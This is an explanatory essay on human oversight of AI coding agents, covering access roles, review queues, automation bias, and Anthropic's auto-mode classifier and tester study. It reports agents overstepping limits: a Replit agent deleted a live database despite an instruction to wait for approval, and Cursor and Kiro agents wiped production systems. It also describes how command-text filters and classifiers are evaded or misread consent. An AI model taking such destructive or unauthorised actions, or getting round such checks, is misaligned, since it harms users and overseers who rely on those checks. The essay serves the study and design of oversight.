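# Access roles and human review queues in the oversight of AI systems

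## Roles, permissions and review queues

Human oversight of an AI system means that particular people can change what the system does. They may approve a proposed action, override a decision, refer a case to someone with more authority, or switch the system off. Software companies set up this kind of oversight for coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and run commands for a user. Health insurers use it for coverage decisions, hospitals for reading scans, and courts for scores that predict reoffending.

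Most of these arrangements rely on access control and a review queue. Access control determines who may do what. A review queue is the list of cases waiting for a reviewer, with rules for what enters it and in what order people work through it. It determines what reviewers see and how long they have. There is an exact theory of access control, older than any of today's AI systems, but no comparably exact theory of queue design.

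### Users, roles and sessions

Under role-based access control (RBAC), people get permissions only through the roles they hold. A permission allows one kind of action on an object, such as reading a patient file, crediting an account or deleting a table. A role is a job function, such as pharmacist or bank teller. An administrator attaches permissions to the role once, and after that only adds and removes people. If fifty clerks each need forty permissions, granting them individually takes 2,000 entries. A clerk role reduces this to ninety entries, one for each person and one for each permission.

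Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave the scheme its first formal description in *Role-Based Access Controls*. They argued against discretionary access control, in which a user who has access to something can pass that access on to others. They pointed out that users in a hospital or bank do not own the information. A doctor may prescribe medicine but has no authority to pass that power to a nurse. A developer who lends an AI agent his own login is, in much the same way, passing on access that is not his to give.

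Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, reduced the basic scheme to four sets: users $U$, roles $R$, permissions $P$ and sessions $S$. Two relations connect them. User assignment, $UA \subseteq U \times R$, lists who holds which role, and permission assignment, $PA \subseteq P \times R$, lists what each role carries. One user can hold many roles and one role can have many users; the same goes for roles and permissions. A session is a stretch of work by a single user, who switches on some or all of his or her roles for it. The permissions available in session $s$ are then

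$$\bigcup_{r \,\in\, roles(s)} \{\, p \mid (p, r) \in PA \,\}$$

which leaves out whatever the user's inactive roles carry. Sandhu and colleagues took a user to be a human being, but noted that the idea extends to "intelligent autonomous agents".

The 1992 paper states the same logic as three rules. A user can act only with an active role, the user must be allowed to hold that role, and the role must permit the action. These conditions are necessary, but Ferraiolo and Kuhn explicitly said that a role's permission does not guarantee that the action will go ahead, because the system may add further conditions. Their example is a trainee in the supervisor role who gets only part of a supervisor's powers. An approval requirement is another such condition, under which the system holds a permitted action until another person agrees.

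According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* project page, the first commercial products based on the 1992 model appeared in 1994, and a unified model combined the two models in 2000. The American National Standards Institute adopted the unified model in February 2004 as standard 359-2004. A revision followed in 2012, and the Information Technology Industry Council (2022) reaffirmed that text ten years later.

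Roles can also inherit permissions from one another. In a hospital, the physician role has all the permissions of the health-care provider role and more, and the primary-care physician role adds to those of the physician. Inheritance saves work and follows the lines of authority in most organisations, but it also accumulates permissions in the most senior roles. This works against the principle of least privilege, under which a user should have no more permissions than the job requires. Sessions help because a person with a powerful role can leave it switched off until a task requires it.

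### Separation of duties and dual approval

Separation of duties means that no one may both request and approve the same action. The standard example is a payment, which one employee initiates and another authorises. Ferraiolo and Kuhn described two ways to enforce this rule. Under static separation, nobody who can initiate payments can ever authorise them, so the system only has to check role assignments. This is rigid and may be unworkable in a small office. Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but never authorise a payment they initiated, so the system has to check the user's identity as well as their role each time they try to authorise a payment.

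*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the static rule as a pair $(rs, n)$, where $rs$ is a set of roles, $n \geq 2$, and no user may hold $n$ or more roles from the set. With four purchasing roles and $n = 3$, an employee may hold any two of them. The constraint also applies to roles that inherit from those in the set. If a billing clerk may not also be an accounts receivable clerk, they may not be the accounts receivable supervisor either, because the supervisor role inherits the accounts receivable clerk's permissions.

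Their dynamic rule applies the same pair to the roles that a user has active in a session, which makes it weaker than the 1992 rule. If a developer files a request in the morning, closes the developer role, and returns in the afternoon as a reviewer, she has never had both roles active at once. The 2001 constraint therefore does not stop her from approving her own request, but the 1992 rule does. An organisation that buys software advertised as having "dynamic separation of duty" should find out which rule the software enforces.

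Dual approval is a different rule, under which two authorised people must each agree before an action goes ahead. The two rules are easy to confuse because both require a second person, but dual approval alone allows the requester to be one of the two approvers. An organisation that applies both rules needs three people for each action, a requester and two approvers.

NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, lists dual authorisation (its name for dual approval) among the possible safeguards for deleting backups, protecting audit records and changing system configurations. According to the entry on the general control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, pairs of approvers can collude, so organisations should consider rotating the duty. According to the same entry, waiting for a second approval is a risk when public or environmental safety depends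 on an immediate response.

### Five powers

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least five powers, and a person may hold one of them without the others.

Approving means letting a proposed action or decision take effect. A reviewer with only this power can accept or reject what the system proposes but not change it. Overriding means replacing a system's output, or another person's decision, with one's own, for example by ordering the agent to archive the table instead of deleting it. Escalating means passing the case to someone with more authority or expertise, which is useful only if such a person exists and has time to deal with it.

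Unlike these other permissions, the permission to stop the system affects more than a single case. A reviewer who can override but not stop may correct the same error repeatedly while the system keeps producing it. Stopping also halts harmless work along with the harmful. Still, the argument for requiring two people to approve an action such as a deletion is mostly an argument for letting one person halt the agent carrying it out.

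Another permission lets its holder change the rules that decide what gets reviewed. The holder can remove a review without approving anything, by raising a threshold or deleting a line from a list. Sandhu and colleagues classed permissions of this sort separately, as administrative permissions, and allowed only administrative roles to hold them. They also described an older practice on mainframe computers, in which an operator could use every resource but not change permissions, a security officer could change permissions but not use the resources, and an auditor could read the records. Under NIST's control on separation of duties, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit.

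### A request to delete a production table

Take an invented company whose developer asks a coding agent to tidy up an old application. The agent finds a table called orders_2019 in the production database (the live one, which serves customers), finds no code that uses it, and proposes to delete it. The company requires two approvals for any deletion in production, and neither may come from the requester. Once both are in, a separate deployment service runs the command. The company has divided the five powers like this:

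| Role | Approve the deletion | Override | Escalate | Stop the agent | Change the review rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | Yes, by filing a request | Its own run only | No |
| Requester | No | No | Yes, after a refusal | Yes | No |
| Reviewer | Yes, as one of two | The agent's proposal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Senior reviewer | Yes, as one of two | The agent's proposal or a reviewer's decision | Yes, to management | Yes | No |
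| Administrator | No | No | No | Yes, by revoking its access | Yes, with a second administrator |
| Auditor | No | No | Yes, by reporting a finding | No | No |

Suppose first that the agent skips the request and sends the delete command straight to the database. The database rejects the command because the agent's role only permits reading in production. This is a much stronger barrier than telling the agent to ask first, because the model may not follow a prompt instruction, while the permission limit holds whatever the model does. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on code changes, although the user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had explicitly told it not to proceed without human approval.

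Access roles limit an agent only as long as it has an identity of its own. If the agent can find and use a credential with wider powers, the database checks that credential, finds the permission and deletes the table. Something similar seems to have happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the firm's production database in nine seconds, along with the backups. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of such cases, adds that the agent was working on a test environment, that it reportedly used a broadly scoped access token, and that the hosting provider Railway later helped to recover the data. On that account, nobody broke an access rule, but the token carried far more permission than the task needed, which is a failure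 of least privilege.

At the invented company, the agent now files a proper request on behalf of the developer, who also holds the reviewer role and tries to approve it. Dynamic separation of duties in the 1992 sense blocks her approval only if the system has recorded her as the requester. If the record names only the agent, the requester and the approver look like different parties and the check passes. So a request from an agent needs to name both the agent and the person it is working for.

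A senior reviewer inherits the reviewer role and might try to give both approvals, one in each role. The system therefore has to count people, not roles. The example for several approvers in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a page of sample code for developers who build agents on its cloud, rejects a second vote from the same user. But it doesn't compare the approvers with the requester, so a developer who copied it unchanged would get dual approval without separation of duties. The same identity check has to cover overrides. When a senior reviewer reverses a colleague's refusal, the reversal counts as one approval, and someone else must give the other.

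The administrator role lacks permission to approve the deletion, but an administrator can assign roles and could take the reviewer role first. A constraint that makes administrative and ordinary roles mutually exclusive prevents this. Sandhu and colleagues mention this option, and warn elsewhere that a security officer can configure RBAC so that it violates the principles it supports. The administrator could also remove table deletions from the list of actions that need review. Approval rules can't prevent that because no request reaches an approver, which is why the last column of the table requires a second administrator.

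A request passes when it names both the agent and the developer and has approvals from a reviewer and a senior reviewer who had no part in it.

### The parts of a review queue

RBAC does not cover the review queue itself. Sandhu and colleagues excluded control over sequences of operations from their model, such as the steps a purchase requisition must pass through before it becomes an order, and suggested layering other controls on top. They also left out duties, meaning obligations to perform a task. A role can permit someone to review a request, but RBAC doesn't require anyone to do it, so the queue has to impose that requirement.

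A review queue starts with a trigger, the test that sends a case to a person instead of letting the system decide it. The trigger can be based on the type of action, a sum of money, a risk score, or the system's low confidence. Cloudflare advises requiring confirmation only for actions with meaningful consequences, such as payments, emails and changes to data. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that the trigger sends to people.

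Cloudflare recommends showing the reviewer exactly what the action will do, with all its arguments. For the table deletion, that means the literal command and the database it will run against. A reviewer would also want to know the number of rows, when anything last read the table, and whether a backup exists somewhere the command cannot touch. The agent's own explanation is useful, but the agent is the party under review. The system must also run the same command that the reviewer approved. In one of Cloudflare's designs, the software records the pending call and its arguments, then pauses. After approval, it replays the earlier steps from its log and executes that call. This keeps the command the same, but the database can still change during the pause, so a table that was idle when the agent requested the deletion may be in use when the command runs.

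Routing determines which reviewer gets a case. A database engineer can judge whether a table is in use, and a lawyer can judge whether the company must keep the records, so a queue that sends every case to whoever is free won't reliably get either judgement. The queue's order determines whether the oldest case, the most dangerous one or the one nearest its deadline comes first. Cloudflare's sample adds new requests to the end of the list, which works for expense claims but is a poor way to handle emergencies.

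Every case also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens if nobody responds. In the Cloudflare examples, a reminder goes out after four hours, the case moves to a manager after twenty-four, and the wait ends after seven days. The sample code then raises an error and the action does not happen, which engineers call failing closed. The alternative, failing open, lets the action proceed if nobody objects in time, so a reviewer who is too busy to respond has in effect approved it. Failing closed is clearly right for deleting a table, but less clearly right when delay could cause harm, as when a patient is waiting for treatment. In such situations, it is usually better to pass the case to somebody who will respond.

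Cloudflare's example logs each decision, the name of the person who made it, the time and an optional reason. However, the sample's approve button passes the fixed word "admin" as the approver's name, so a log built from this code would not show who made the decision. The page also describes the log as immutable, but the code creates an ordinary database table inside the agent's own storage. NIST's catalogue lists stronger ways to protect a log, including write-once media and storage on a separate physical system.

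### Review before the action, after it, and by sample

In the example so far, all review happens before the action. This can prevent harm, but it makes all the work wait, including the harmless majority. Review after the action lets the work proceed and has a person check it later. That suits actions that someone can undo, such as putting the wrong label on a photograph, saving a draft in the wrong folder, or issuing a refund that the company can recover. It would have done little for PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds and included the backups.

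When there are too many cases to check, organisations review a sample. A random sample does something that a trigger cannot, because it includes cases that the system considered safe. If reviewers see only what the trigger sends them, they learn nothing about the cases it missed, and nobody can calculate the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong cases that a check stops. A sample is poor at catching individual cases, however. If a share $p$ of actions is harmful and reviewers check $n$ of them at random, the chance that at least one harmful action turns up is

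$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions a week and reviewers check 200. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the sample has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one harmful action. If one in a thousand is harmful, the chance drops to about 18 per cent, and most of the roughly ten harmful actions a week go unseen. Both figures optimistically assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. Sampling can therefore measure common faults, but for rare and severe ones a company still needs to review actions before they happen or withhold the necessary permission from the agent.

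### Automation bias and habituation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. It first became a concern in aviation and process control, where computers took over much of the routine work decades ago. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves the human operator to monitor the machine and handle whatever its designers could not automate, while removing the daily practice that kept the operator skilled. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). People made errors of omission, missing problems the machine had not flagged, and errors of commission, following wrong advice. Experts and novices both made these errors, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented them. A review queue invites both kinds.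 Because the system selects which cases enter the queue, reviewers can assume the rest are fine, and a screen that shows the system's recommendation next to the evidence gives them an answer before they have examined the evidence themselves.

Habituation is the fall in attention that follows many similar requests that turned out to be harmless. Psychologists used the word for the weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and operators of aircraft and industrial plants know the effect from alarms that sound often and seldom mean anything. Bainbridge described a related problem, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for long when almost nothing happens on it. Repetition alone causes habituation, even without advice from a machine, so it can affect even the simplest permission prompt, the message in which an AI agent asks its user to allow one action. It is also hard to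 see from outside. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and his approval rate, the share of reviewed cases he approves, will be almost the same as that of a colleague who reads every line. To tell them apart, somebody has to recheck a sample of their decisions or add a request that should be rejected to the queue.

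## Permission prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, runs on the user's own computer, where it reads and edits files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and connects to other services. The person who gives it a task normally also approves its actions, so there is no separation of duties. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that could change something and shows a permission prompt with the proposed command. The user has no time limit for answering, but the task is paused until they do.

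In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement as the default for individual and team subscribers. New sessions start in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence for the change, including an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous prompt. An update to it on 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps.

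### How Claude Code settles an action

Claude Code first compares a proposed action with a list of permission rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. If a developer allows every command of the version-control program git but denies git push, which sends code to a shared server, the push stays blocked. Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. An organisation can also add a hook, its own script that runs before the prompt and can refuse the action, force a prompt or skip one, but a hook can't override a deny or ask rule.

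When no rule matches, the next step depends on the mode. The agent can read files without approval in either mode. In Manual mode, it asks the user before doing most other things. In Auto mode, it can also edit files in the project folder, except in a few protected places such as its own configuration. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that everything else in Auto mode, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

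Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and confirms or lifts the block. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own actions, and the output of earlier commands because it could contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel.

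The classifier is instructed to check whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action helps with the task. Suppose the developer who asked an agent to tidy up an old application uses auto mode, and the agent's credential can delete production tables. The default block list includes deleting stored data that the agent did not create and the user did not name, so the classifier should block the deletion of the orders_2019 table. If she tells the agent to delete the table by name, the classifier will probably allow it, because her request also serves as approval.

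When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Some actions stay blocked even if the user requests them. Anthropic calls these hard denies, and the main example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. If no user is present, the system fails closed, in the terms of the previous section, so the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on with other work.

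Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier treats this as a reason to block the deployment. But Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule, so unlike a deny rule, it can be lost when Claude Code condenses older messages in a long conversation.

### What users and administrators control

| Setting | User | Administrator |
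|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Chooses it and can switch during a session | Sets the starting mode, and can remove auto mode or bypass mode |
| Allow, ask and deny rules | Writes personal and project rules | Writes rules that users cannot override, and can switch off all others |
| Systems the classifier trusts | Can add some | Can add the organisation's own |
| Hard denies | Can get around them by leaving auto mode | Can add more |
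| Limits of three and twenty blocks | No control | No control |

Bypass mode skips nearly all prompts and checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Users can switch away from the starting mode an administrator sets, so an administrator who wants to prevent the use of a mode has to disable it explicitly. A sample settings file from Anthropic disables bypass mode and also makes Claude Code ignore every permission rule written by users or projects. According to Anthropic, administrators can enter such settings in a web console, and those without access must ask an Owner or Primary Owner of the organisation's account. Administrators can also list the code repositories, storage and domains the organisation trusts, which Anthropic suggests doing to stop the classifier from blocking routine internal work.

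Unless an administrator steps in, the user can change the review rules as well as approve actions. Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command writes a permanent allow rule for that command in that project. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many users had in effect used their control over the rules to remove the review. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules so that the most dangerous commands reach the classifier, and restores them when the user leaves that mode.

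### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study that the testers knew as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

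The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
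|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose that a command runs only if both the classifier and the person let it through. The two together would have stopped

$$\frac{137 + 800 + 6}{1{,}053} = \frac{943}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%$$

against 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. Adding a person to the classifier gains about half a percentage point.

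At their overall catch rate of 13.6 per cent, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they stopped only 6. Those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first, and here the failures overlapped.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, but part of it could have another cause. Testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, and Anthropic's account doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. Habituation also can't explain why testers missed about 83 per cent of the commands early on.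 Showing people fewer prompts would help, but these figures suggest they would still miss most dangerous commands.

The 13.6 per cent figure may well not hold for developers at work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone who assumes that a test environment is disposable has little reason to study a command before approving it. With 1,053 testers, the average is precise to within about two percentage points. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the study can't show whether some people are reliably good at spotting them, or whether developers become more careful after losing a database. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

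Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it commissioned the study, sells the product and published the figures to support a change it was announcing. An independent repetition on developers' own projects would be very valuable. Still, people would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier. The classifier probably does outperform users who click through dozens of prompts a day, even if the experiment exaggerates the gap.

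The same table gives reason to doubt that returning to manual approval after repeated blocks is an effective safeguard. Testers approved 800 (about 85 per cent) of the 937 commands that the classifier had blocked, and the fallback sends this kind of command to a person. A user who has just seen three blocks in a row may look harder at the next prompt, but the experiment didn't test that.

### False alarms, misses and flagged sessions

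Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so it could not measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic reported in the engineering post that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 from its employees' real work. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent. The slower second stage removes most of those false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

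The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 11 per cent in the experiment. With so few real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. All these figures come from a classifier that ran on Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, so the current rates may differ.

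In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushed, which overwrites the history on the shared server, and the classifier accepted the vague request as permission. This may be why the real cases were harder than the experiment. A clearly dangerous command is easier to reject when it is unrelated to the user's request than when it almost follows from it.

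Because harmful actions are rare, most of the classifier's blocks could be false alarms even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about forty, so roughly five blocks in six would be false alarms. People who get a prompt after repeated blocks would then usually be right to approve it, and they could go back to approving prompts out of habit.

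*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article, reported that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, included a block, and took this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But by the same arithmetic, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block. The Gusto figure shows that blocks are infrequent, but not that they prevented any harmful actions.

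Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the severity of the harm from 0 to 10 and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

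Auto mode was optional at the time, so sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic had already warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users took that advice, the manual sessions included more production work and therefore more opportunities for production-level damage, regardless of who or what checked the commands. Auto mode also requires a fairly recent model, so some manual sessions may have run on older, more error-prone ones. Auto mode sessions run longer without a pause, which could bias the comparison in the other direction. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they are not rates of harm among all sessions. If the safety systems flag the two modes for different reasons, even the comparison between modes is unreliable. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence to it.

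### Commands, plans and batches of changes

Users reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39 per cent of its plans for whole tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands.

Neither figure measures the share of dangerous actions that users catch. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Many rejected plans were probably harmless too. The button for rejecting one reads "No, keep planning", and a user may press it because he wants a different design. Even so, users plainly have opinions about plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which he knows better than anyone, whereas he can often learn very little from a shell command.

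This suggests that people should review larger units than single commands, but approving a plan can't replace checking each step. A plan to remove unused tables may be sensible, but the agent can still do harm by picking the wrong table. Claude Code lets the user approve a plan and continue in auto mode, so a person judges the aim and the classifier checks the steps. This division seems reasonable, though Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

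Another option is to review the results in one batch at the end. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents that misused their access to files, or of weaknesses that would let them. The reports covered 13 coding tools, and 97 concerned Claude Code. User review was a factor in 105 reports, the model in 168 and the software around the model in 218. In 80 of the 105, the user had let every action through without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (a few reports involved both). For instance, approving python3 setup.py permits whatever that script contains. Where the reports included whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent of the harm was irreversible. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because people rarely write about the days when nothing went wrong.

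Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and decides once. YoloFS still requires permission before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, YoloFS held the changes for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. YoloFS would not have protected orders_2019, because it only covers files and a command to a remote database takes effect at once.

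Reviewing changes in batches also works only if the user spots what is wrong with them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote the code. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only the basics, and in two of the six tasks the code passed those checks but contained a defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39 per cent). Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent.

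In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory test, but they often chose the wrong check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. One program for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, but the supplied example could not. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence in the work is weak evidence that it is correct.

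A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Success also ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the defect, so the overall rate of 39 per cent is specific to these tasks. Comparing it with the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment would mean little, because finding an error in a function over several minutes is a different job from answering a prompt.

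*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps people catch errors by Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, in three studies of 12 people each. With the existing log of steps, people missed small errors that changed the result. When the task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were also more confident in the agent with the new screen than with the old display. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the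 agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Human supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that agents were better at avoiding manipulative web pages when people supervised them, but supervising narrowed people's attention and took more mental effort.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise agents while doing their own work, and the agents produce more steps than anyone can follow, so approval becomes routine. Mitchell and colleagues also extend Bainbridge's point about lost skill from industrial operators to people who delegate work to AI agents.

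Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed the whole loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired user approves a smooth summary without reading it, the approval may count as a success, and training then favours summaries that are easy to approve.

The claim about attention fits the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. The claim about lost skill is harder to assess. It is based on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and users' self-reports, and an experiment with one session per person can't test it.

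Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks for permission. The second is that better explanations may solve the problem. They answer that explanations require the same attention that is already running short, and the results from Magentic-UI support this. The third is that better-trained models may make oversight unnecessary. They answer that the training itself relies partly on human ratings, which get worse as the raters tire.

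Anthropic's figures are a harder problem for Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend automated checks as a supplement to human review, for properties that need no judgement. In the experiment, the automated check did nearly all the reviewing, with a person as the supplement, even though the question needed judgement. One could accept Mitchell and colleagues' diagnosis and conclude that people should approve far fewer actions.

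Several of their remedies are consistent with that conclusion. They favour reviewing related changes in batches, reserving prompts for decisions that need a person, and moving reviewers between tasks before they tire. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A company could run the same test on its own developers, who have real work at stake, and offer a break or retraining to those who miss an error. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to rate performance.

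They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approval. In Claude Code, the reviewer does benefit, because the user who answers the permission prompts is waiting for the task to finish.

### Keeping manual review for production changes

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although people in one experiment approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if the review differs from the one in the experiment, with few prompts and a reviewer who knows the system and has a stake in the outcome. Users know what they agreed to, whereas the classifier's typical mistake is to misread it. A deleted production database can be impossible to recover, so even a modest increase in the share of dangerous commands caught may be worth a few minutes' delay.

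Some customers already work this way, according to Vorwerck. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. The vendor chose these examples of careful users, and they don't measure how many errors those users catch.

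An ask rule is more reliable than switching modes, which the user has to remember to do. The rule forces a prompt for chosen commands and leaves the rest to auto mode, so prompts stay rare. But it matches the text of a command, and an agent can often get the same effect with different text. Zhong and colleagues counted 52 reports in which a filter on command text failed because it didn't account for what the command would do. A permission limit is therefore also needed, such as the read-only access to production in the orders_2019 example. A colleague who didn't ask for the deletion can then check the table and run the command with their own credential.

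## Who signs off on code written by AI

In December 2025, a disruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, use to track their cloud spending. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the live system. Two months later, the Financial Times reported this as an outage caused by an AI tool, and Amazon publicly disputed the report. The dispute was about what the agent had permission to do and who should have had to approve its changes.

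### The Kiro disruption

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to the summary, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

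Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have done the same. The disruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. The newspaper had reported a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that this second outage affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

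The two accounts largely match on access. An engineer had too many permissions, and the agent used them. The accounts differ on whether it mattered that an agent was involved. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But engineers often hold permissions they never use, whereas an agent may try any permitted step that seems to finish the task, including one its user would never have considered. Besides correcting the role, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which protects against a bad change even when everyone's permissions are correct.

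### Agents that inherit a user's role

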